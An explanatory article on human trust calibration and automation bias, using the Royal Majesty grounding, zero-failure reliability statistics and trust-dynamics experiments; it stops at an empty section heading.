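# Trust in software and its actual failure rate: calibration and automation bias among operators of critical systems

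## What does it mean for trust to match a system's failure rate?

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's reliability, meaning the share of uses in which it performs correctly. Pilots, clinicians, control-room operators and ships' officers seldom know the true failure rate of the software they depend on. They judge it from use, training and what colleagues tell them, and that judgment influences how closely they check the software. Operators who trust it too much miss failures, and those who trust it too little ignore or switch off equipment that would have helped them. Research on the problem grew out of aviation accidents and goes back more than 50 years, according to the psychologist Chris Wickens in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*.

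### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 10:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the cable to the ship's GPS antenna, which began to separate about 52 minutes into the voyage (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea steadily pushed the ship off course to the west-southwest,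 and the autopilot, which steered by the receiver's positions, did not correct for the drift.

The receiver gave a warning by chirping for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and showing the small letters "SOL" and "DR", which stayed on its screen. But it was in the chart room, behind the main console, and the installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The officers relied more on the autopilot's position-fix alarm, which sounded whenever the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed data, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted.

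Throughout the voyage, the officers could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system with transmitters on land. Loran-C showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two officers testified that they had occasionally compared the two systems. The chief officer recalled a gap of only about a mile at 5 and 6 p.m., which is hard to reconcile with where the ship must have been by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

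Around 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, one that marks a wreck some 15 miles away. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never found the next buoy in the lane but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light to him, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports and took no action. By the time the ship struck, its GPS had been without satellite data for about 33 and a half hours. (The NTSB writes of more than 34 hours, which fits the time since departure.)

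These officers had seen the GPS signal degrade before, for a few minutes at a time. When it did, the radar map jumped about and the position-fix alarm usually sounded, so they had reasonably learned to expect a GPS failure to be obvious. The June 9 failure was a silent failure, one that gives the user no sign that anything is wrong, except in this case a one-second warning in the chart room. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, together with the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had.

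### Trust and calibration

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers had defined it as an intention (the willingness to be vulnerable) or a behaviour (the act of depending on someone). Lee and See distinguish these using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit.

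Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See graph it with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust, or undertrust, below. Wickens draws a similar graph but labels the horizontal axis reliability, defined as one minus the failure rate. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a reliability of 0.999, near the right-hand edge. Wickens places "black swan" failures there, which are so rare that the typical user has never encountered one.

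Trust ratings are hard to place on the graph because reliability is a proportion and a rating of six out of seven is not. There is no correct rating to put on the diagonal for a system with a reliability of 0.999. A researcher can place someone on the graph with any strictness only by asking them to estimate the failure rate. With ratings, it is safer to test only whether trust rises and falls with reliability. A person who sits exactly on the diagonal still has to decide how often to check the system, which also depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed failure would do. On the Royal Majesty, a check took little effort, since the receiver was in the room where the officers already plotted their charts.

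Trust can match a system's average reliability without matching its reliability at a given moment. The ship's GPS had given good positions nearly all the time since the ship entered service in 1992, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed two independent sources. Their high trust was probably about right as a long-run average but badly wrong for this voyage. Lee and See call the missing quality temporal specificity, which is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what a system can do. Functional specificity is high when trust follows differences in capability between a system's parts and modes. An officer who had it would have trusted the GPS receiver, the radar map and the position-fix alarm each to a different degree. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences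 in trust.

What people know about a system affects how well their trust matches its failure rate. Lee and See sort that knowledge into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). The Royal Majesty's officers had seen how their system performed over several years but knew much less about how it worked. The NTSB judged that they probably did not know that the position-fix alarm could not detect when the receiver was in dead-reckoning mode. Uneventful voyages, however many, would not have revealed this limitation.

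### What people do with a system they trust

Trust influences whether operators use a system but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is not worth the effort. Wickens adds that people do not use automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves, and use automation they distrust when the workload is high or a supervisor insists.

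Lee and See use "reliance" for all dependence on automation. A narrower usage separates reliance, acting as if all is well because the system is silent, from compliance, acting on what the system reports or recommends. The distinction is useful because people who rely on silence can overlook a real problem that the system fails to report (a miss), while people who comply can waste effort on a reported problem that does not exist (a false alarm). Verification, which means checking a system's output against independent information before accepting it, protects against both.

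In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They attributed disuse commonly to false alarms, which they blamed on designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a condition is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every case but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is responding to the fact that most of its warnings are false, but will sooner or later ignore a true one. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people who must supervise it. The NTSB's criticisms of the Royal Majesty's bridge fit that description fairly well.

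Depending on a system at the wrong moment leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the officers did not question the GPS because the position-fix alarm did not sound. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output although other available information contradicts it, as when the second officer kept relying on the map display despite the missing buoy and the lookouts' reports.

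### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers have explained such errors in two ways. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than is warranted, so that operators miss its failures or notice them late. The idea comes from studies of operators who monitor an automated process while doing other work. Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. That idea comes from researchers who study decision-making, and they see the computer's answer as a mental shortcut.

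Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where attention goes. An operator with several tasks has limited attention and withdraws some of it from the automated task. If the system then misses a problem, the operator misses it too, and the result can be called either complacency or an omission error. Commission errors often have the same cause, with the operator accepting wrong advice after looking at only some of the data that would have exposed it. Skipping a check has no bad consequence while the system is working, so the operator learns that skipping is safe and checks even less.

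It is harder to explain why some people look at the contradicting data and still follow the wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey allowed that some of them discount what they see. For others, they proposed a subtler lapse of attention, in which people look at the information without taking it in.

Inattention is a good explanation for why the officers missed the letters "SOL" and "DR". They knew what the letters meant and read coordinates off the same small screen hour after hour, yet all of them testified that they had not seen them. Inattention explains the second officer's conduct less well. He heard and acknowledged the lookouts' reports, and the NTSB described his conduct as a bias in decision-making toward the map display. We can't tell from his testimony whether he weighed the reports and dismissed them or never really processed them. The difference matters for prevention, because a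 louder alarm helps someone whose attention is elsewhere but may do nothing for someone who has already decided that the display is right.

### Systems that alert, recommend or act

The opportunities for error also depend on how much of the job the system takes over. Wickens describes a scheme, developed with Parasuraman and the engineer Thomas Sheridan, that runs from directing a person's attention, as a warning light does, through diagnosis and advice, to carrying out the action, as an autopilot does. Medical diagnostic assistants and an airliner's collision-avoidance system, which gives the spoken instruction to climb, fall in between. The term "decision aid" covers everything except carrying out the action.

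With an alert, the person still has to find out what is wrong and choose a response, and may notice along the way that the alert was false. When the system recommends a response, that work is already done, so the person can comply without looking at the evidence. When the system acts on its own, any error takes effect unless somebody intervenes. All of this was present on the bridge of the Royal Majesty, where an alarm stayed silent, a map showed the officers the wrong position, and an autopilot kept steering. As Wickens summarizes the trade-off, more automation helps more while it works but makes the human response worse when it fails.

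### Three ways to measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask participants to rate it on a scale, sometimes after every trial so that researchers can track how ratings change with experience. Researchers can also measure behaviour rather than attitude, by recording how often people accept a system's advice or how much of the underlying information they look at before accepting it. Wickens reports that the correlation between ratings and behaviour is positive but often low, and warns against using trust ratings as a stand-in for dependence.

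Some of the disagreement is to be expected if trust is only one influence on behaviour. A nurse who must follow the software's dosing advice will always accept it, whatever she thinks of it. Each behavioural measure also has its own weakness. Acceptance is ambiguous when the person would have done the same thing without the advice, so the informative trials are those in which the advice differs from what the person would have done, especially those in which it is wrong. Counting checks measures verification more directly, but people also check for reasons other than doubt, such as a rule that requires it, and a check is useful only if its information is independent of the system being checked. The crew of the Royal Majesty would have looked careful by this measure, because they plotted the ship's position every hour and the master visited or telephoned the bridge two to four times a watch,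 but the officers took the hourly positions from the GPS.

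## How much trust does a clean record justify?

A navigation receiver that has worked 1,000 times out of 1,000 might have a failure rate of one in a million, one in 10,000 or even, with some luck, one in 500. Judging whether an operator trusts it too much or too little requires first working out what a perfect statistician would conclude from the same record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, the chance of 1,000 clean uses is about 37%. If it fails once in 100 uses, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. By convention, statisticians reject failure rates that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.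 Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the cutoff is a failure rate of about 3/n.

That result is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean uses, we can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean uses. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. They gave it for n above 30. For shorter records, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. After a single clean use, that bound is 95%.

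People do conclude that something is safe after it goes well once. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation-safety consultancy, describes a British track gang that had a near miss with a train at Bessacarr in 2015. The gang had already walked back from the work site once that day with trains still running, without incident, and assumed it would be fine to do it again after lunch.

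### What the observer knew beforehand

The rule of three uses only the number of clean uses, but an operator usually knows more, such as how older models behaved or what the manufacturer found in testing. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the record. The usual choice is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* uses. After *n* clean uses it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is the probability that the next use fails.

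A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 clean uses, it gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure on the next use and a 95% bound of 0.3%, the same bound as the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, gives about 1 in 2,000 and a bound of 0.19%. Statisticians call both priors "noninformative" because they are supposed to let the data determine the result, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that they don't when the data contain no failures. Both are also strange starting beliefs, since they give even odds that the system fails more than half the time.

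Winkler and colleagues prefer to put real knowledge into the prior. In their example, an established contrast agent, which radiologists inject before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, more than ten times the old agent's risk. But if a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky, the same 167 patients give a bound of 0.11%. Most of the sixteenfold difference comes from the assumption that the two agents are alike, and 167 patients are far too few to test it.

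The choice between a bound and a mean matters as well. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Anyone who took this record to mean a false-alarm rate of zero would have concluded that Casey certainly had the disorder. The rule-of-three bound on the false-alarm rate, 3 in 13,000, makes the probability 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues started from a prior based on expert advice, with a mean false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Updating it with the 13,000 negatives lowered the mean to 1 in 14,000, which makes the probability 5.3%. The bound, though meant to be cautious, therefore understated the danger to Casey by a factor of three. Winkler and colleagues conclude that decisions should use the mean or the whole distribution.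 *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that when an analyst combines several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

Even after that perfect record, the test's first alarm was about 95% likely to be false, because the disorder is so rare.

### Why testing cannot show one failure per billion hours

Designers of flight controls and similar systems aim for failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether anyone could confirm such figures by running the software and waiting for failures. Under the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy.

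In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

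Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system is idle for much of its normal operation. Software that receives one input a day, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip. Somebody also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

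One way engineers have tried to shorten the wait is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. They extended each program's trend to the required level and calculated that finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

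Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the software and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that a shared flaw could also stay hidden for a very long time. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely end without a joint failure.

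Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly concluded, in a 1993 article on validating ultra-high dependability, that with a uniform prior, a system with n clean uses has a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, of getting through the next n. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has roughly even odds of running for another. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Standards bodies accept this point in principle. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

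Strong trust in critical software therefore has to be based mostly on things other than its record, such as how its makers designed it and checked the design. Such information is part of what Lee and See called process knowledge, and few operators have much of it.

### What weakens the inference

The calculations so far assume that somebody notices every failure, that the failure rate stays constant, and that uses are independent. None of these assumptions fully holds for real records, and the resulting errors nearly always make the system look more reliable than it is.

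A clean record leaves out failures that nobody noticed. If users notice only a share s of failures, a clean record of n uses bounds the failure rate at 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. With one failure in ten noticed, 1,000 apparently clean uses rule out only rates above 3%. An operator who has stopped checking may notice almost no failures, in which case a longer clean record adds almost no evidence. Only uses in which somebody would have noticed a failure should count. Very few of the hourly position fixes on the Royal Majesty would have counted, because the officers took them from the same GPS receiver.

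After an update, the old record describes an earlier version of the system. How much of it still applies depends on what changed, which the user often can't see, as when a vendor replaces the AI model behind a familiar product. A cautious observer would restart the count, while a less cautious one would treat the old record as a prior and give it less weight. Even without updates, the failure rate may vary over time. Butler and Finelli note that this makes testing even harder, since testers would have to estimate a separate rate for every stage of a mission.

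New operating conditions also weaken the evidence from a clean record. Software fails because of flaws present from the start, rather than wear, and a flaw causes a failure whenever the right input comes along. The failure rate therefore depends on the inputs as much as on the program. A thousand uses may include only two under some rare condition, such as a lost satellite signal. If both are clean, the bound on the failure rate under that condition is still 78%. An excellent overall record can therefore leave open whether the system will work when it matters most.

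Some defects strike every copy of a program at once. Ten thousand installations that have each run for a year give 10,000 years of experience, which is real evidence about faults that hit one machine at a time. It is much weaker evidence about a date that the software mishandles, because every copy will meet that date together, so the whole fleet has in that respect been through only one trial. Such a defect also causes a larger loss, because a backup that runs the same software fails along with the system it was meant to replace.

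### When a check pays for itself

An operator who knew the exact failure rate would still have to decide whether to check. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the loss from doing the check, such as lost time. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so the operator should check when p × d × L is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/(d × L).

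Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error causes 200 hours (12,000 minutes) of work. Checking every output is then worth the time if the software fails more often than 2/(0.9 × 12,000), or once in 5,400 uses. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than that, the operator needs about 3 × 5,400, or roughly 16,000, uses without a failure. At 20 uses per working day, that takes more than three years. It takes longer if the operator's evidence comes from these same checks, because they miss one error in ten.

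Meeting that standard means checking 16,000 outputs, which takes about 540 hours, well over twice the loss from a single uncaught error. The reasoning of Winkler and colleagues suggests comparing the threshold with the mean estimate instead. With a uniform prior, the mean drops below 1 in 5,400 after about 5,400 clean uses, and with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, after about 2,700. An operator with good outside evidence that the software fails less than once in 10,000 uses could reasonably skip the check from the first day. The 95% standard makes more sense for a hospital considering deleting a check from its written procedures, since a mistake there would affect many people and could last for years.

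When a failure could be very expensive, an operator's clean record can't show that the risk is low enough to justify skipping a check. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million. If a comparison with Loran-C took two dollars' worth of an officer's time and had a 90% chance of exposing the error, it was worth making unless the chance of such a loss was below about 1 in 3 million. No officer could have gathered enough clean fixes in a career to show that the chance was that low.

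### Can it be rational to miss a failure?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, used this kind of reasoning to attack the idea of complacency. An operator with a dozen instruments can look at only one at a time, so it makes sense to check more often those that change or fail more often. Even on the best possible schedule, some failures will occur between checks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency unless an investigator can show that the operator checked less often than the best schedule required. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

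In a simple model, even a rational operator can discover failures days late. Suppose a system breaks down at random at a rate of λ per hour and stays broken until somebody checks it. If each check takes c minutes, checking every T hours takes c/T minutes per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, and if each of those hours loses g minutes of work, the expected loss is λ × g × T/2 minutes per hour. The sum of checking time and lost work is lowest when T = √(2c/(λg)). With one breakdown per 10,000 hours, a two-minute check and 60 minutes of work lost per undetected hour, the best interval is about 26 hours, and the operator would find a failure 13 hours late on average. If the system were 100 times more reliable, the best interval would be ten times longer and the average delay would be more than five days. An investigator who saw only the delay could easily mistake it for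 negligence.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't by itself clear an operator who missed a failure. It shows that the miss is weak evidence against the operator, but not how often the operator should have been checking. It also takes the operator's estimate of the failure rate as given, and a person may weigh the pros and cons correctly using an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, suggested dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Better information about the failure rate might help someone who failed to see the risk but would do little for someone who accepted it.

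Operators spend time and effort checking software, but passengers or patients may bear the loss if an error goes unnoticed. Skipping a check can therefore be rational for the operator and still leave everyone else worse off, which is a reason for employers to make some checks compulsory.

### Why the best checking rate is hard to compute

All of these formulas require numbers that operators don't have. The failure rate is itself in doubt. The downside of a check includes whatever goes wrong elsewhere while the operator is looking, so it changes from minute to minute. Losses also seldom build up evenly. The Royal Majesty's drift caused no losses for 33 hours, then $7 million in losses at once. A sensible schedule for that ship would have concentrated the checks in the hours before it came near land.

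Each check also adds an observation to the record, a benefit the formulas leave out. Operators therefore have reason to check heavily when a system is new and then taper off, and to keep checking a random sample of outputs even when the threshold no longer justifies it. Without that sample, they would have no way to notice a rise in the failure rate.

Some researchers have tried to define a best strategy anyway. A few of them fixed in advance which checks a simulated control-room task required. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) calculated when an operator should accept an alarm, ignore it or look at the evidence behind it. Participants in the accompanying experiment searched images for threats with an imperfect aid while also doing a tracking task. Over time their behaviour moved toward the calculated optimum, although Schuler writes that the strategy still needs empirical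 validation. Unlike most operators, the participants got feedback after every trial, so they could learn how often the aid was wrong. In related experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to attend more to the tracking, so they would have looked careless if judged only by missed threats.

### Aids that are wrong too often to help

For the many decision aids whose records are far from clean, the question is whether to use them at all. In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments on aids that diagnose or detect a condition. They estimated that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. The estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true threshold could plausibly lie anywhere from the low 40s to the high 90s. It is also a rough average over different tasks, so an aid that is 71% reliable won't necessarily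 help.

More recent work is consistent with the estimate but doesn't narrow it much. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people a detection task with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. A single reliability percentage can also mislead when the condition being detected is rare. An alarm that never sounds is useless, but it is 99.9% reliable if the dangerous condition is present in one check out of 1,000.

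In theory a bad aid should do no harm, because a person who knows how bad it is can ignore it. The existence of a threshold suggests that people don't ignore such aids enough, or that attending to them takes effort. Wickens and Dixon found that performance depended more strongly on the aid's reliability when the workload was high. One explanation, based on the cost model, is that checking the aid takes a busy person away from other work, so they rely on it more and repeat its errors. An aid may therefore do harm only when its operators are busy.

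*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% reliability, below which people would do better to ignore the aid, and describes both too little and too much reliance. When the aid is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person had always followed the aid. People depend on the aid less as its reliability falls, yet they may keep using it below the threshold.

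## How do people's estimates of reliability follow what they see?

Operators see a system succeed or fail one use at a time, and few of them calculate its reliability from that record. To study how trust forms, researchers have repeatedly asked people to rate their trust in a system while using it, with the researchers controlling its failures. The ratings mostly move in the right direction, but how far they move also depends on how recent a failure was, what harm it did and how well the system worked at the start.

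### A simulated pasteurization plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the first such experiments in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

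Trust rose slowly while the pump worked, fell sharply after each fault, and recovered gradually. Lee's (1992) dissertation on the same plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

To describe this, Lee and Moray calculated trust on each trial from trust on the trial before, the plant's performance and any faults. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write the model as

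T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t − 1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t − 1)] + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P(t) is the plant's output divided by its input, F(t) marks whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the φ terms set how much of the past carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.7, φ₃ is zero and a fault cuts trust by three points. If no other fault occurs, trust one trial later will still be 2.1 points lower than it would have been without the fault. The gap will be 1.5 points after two trials and 0.5 points after five.

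In this model, a fault has the same effect whether it follows ten good trials or 10,000. That may be reasonable for an experiment with 60 trials, but it is a strong assumption about a pilot with 20 years of experience. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that the model doesn't explain why these influences should add up, and that it may not apply outside the original experiment.

Lee and Moray also proposed that operators choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and manual control otherwise. Under this rule, an operator with trust of eight and self-confidence of five can lose two points of trust without switching to manual control. Lee found that trust and self-confidence, together with each person's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic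 controllers. In a later version by Gao and Lee, the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence, and part of it carries over from one decision to the next, so people are slow to switch in either direction.

Because of this rule, lost trust can be hard to regain. An operator who switches to manual control no longer sees whether the automatic controller would have worked, so gets no evidence that it has improved. Operators who distrust a controller but leave it on can more easily find out, and Lee found that people monitored untrusted automation more often.

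In a related study from 1996, Muir and Moray asked which beliefs about a machine best predict trust in it. They considered predictability (whether its behaviour can be anticipated from moment to moment), dependability (whether it can be counted on to do its job) and faith (whether it will cope with situations that haven't come up yet). According to a theory of trust between people, predictability matters first and faith last. Muir and Moray found the reverse, with faith the best predictor at the beginning. Other researchers repeated the study in 2021 and did not reproduce this result. They found that dependability was the best predictor from start to finish, and they saw no progression from faith to predictability. Unlike the original participants, those in the replication used automatic control more than manual, so what the two groups saw of the machine differed. The failure to replicate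 concerns which beliefs predict trust, and doesn't cast doubt on the drop in trust after a fault.

### What a single right or wrong answer does to trust

Two faults per person are too few to show why some failures matter more than others. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) exposed people to more faults. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. A decision aid then recommended an answer, and participants made a final choice, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but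 not how often.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice thus lowered trust two to four times as much as right advice raised it. Researchers call this negativity bias, but an unbiased learner would respond in roughly the same way. Someone who thinks an aid is right 75% of the time expects it to succeed, and so learns more from a failure than from a success. If this person updates by the Bayesian method of the previous section and gives every observation equal weight, a failure moves the estimate exactly three times as far as a success. If the estimate is 90%, a failure moves it nine times as far. The comparison is loose because trust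 ratings aren't probabilities, but the imbalance alone doesn't show that people overreact to failures.

The effect of the outcome is better evidence of bias. The aid lost 5.0 points when its wrong advice led participants to abandon a right answer, but only 3.7 when they ignored the advice and were right anyway. The advice was equally wrong both times, so it should have counted equally against the aid. However, participants chose when to follow the advice, so the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways. If people in critical work react similarly, they will learn less than they should from errors that somebody caught, even though these provide evidence about the failure rate with little harm done.

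Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude from this result that trust and self-confidence probably aren't independent, although Lee and Moray's rule treats them as separate quantities.

An experiment with professionals suggests that a person's own judgment plays a similar role. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 licensed pharmacists check photographs of filled prescriptions with an image-recognition system. When the system rejected the right drug, trust fell about two points more (out of 100) if the system had interrupted a pharmacist who had already decided correctly than if it had shown its verdict from the start.

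By the end of Yang and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 56.6 in the group with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. A single success or failure changed trust by about the same amount in all three groups, so the averages differed because the worse aids failed more often. This is fairly good news for calibration, since participants started out knowing nothing about the aids, and after 40 uses the groups' average trust followed the order of the aids' reliability. But the trust figures can't be read directly as estimates of reliability, since the same three groups averaged 50.6, 54.1 and 64.9 on a 12-item trust questionnaire given straight afterwards.

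### A model that keeps count

In practice, trust tends to level off. If every success and failure always had the effects in the table, trust in any aid that is right more than about 81% of the time would climb to 100, and trust in any aid that is right less than about 66% of the time would fall to zero. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that accounts for the leveling off. It describes trust with a Beta distribution, like the one in the previous section, except that α now stands for successes and β for failures. Predicted trust is α/(α + β), on a scale from 0 to 1. Each success raises α by a weight wˢ, and each failure raises β by a weight wᶠ. A statistician would set both weights to one, but Guo and Yang let them differ from person to person.

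Suppose a person starts with α = 8 and β = 2, so trust is 0.80, and successes have weight wˢ = 1 while failures have weight wᶠ = 4. After 20 successes, α is 28 and trust is 28/30, or 0.93. One failure then raises β to 6 and lowers trust to 28/34, or 0.82, which removes most of the gain. Getting back to 0.93 takes 56 more successes. If a failure had the same weight as a success, trust would have fallen only to 0.90, and 14 successes would have restored it.

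Each new event matters less as the counts grow, so trust settles down. For an aid with reliability r, it settles at

r × wˢ / (r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ)

With the weights in the example, trust in a 90% reliable aid would level off at 0.69 and trust in a 99.9% reliable one at 0.996. If we read these numbers as estimates of reliability, both are too low. The second is only 0.003 too low, but it implies a failure rate of four in 1,000 when the true rate is one in 1,000.

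Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, in which drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for failures than for successes. This is stronger evidence of negativity bias than the raw changes in trust, because the model already accounts for failures being more surprising. The model's typical prediction error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model that used only the drones' performance. Participants rated their trust after every trial, but Guo and Yang's model used each person's ratings from only the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that to predict their trust.

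The model predicted some participants' trust very poorly. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Averaging trust across participants can obscure these differences. The model also assumes that the person learns at once whether the system was right and that the system's reliability never changes.

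### Predicting the next answer

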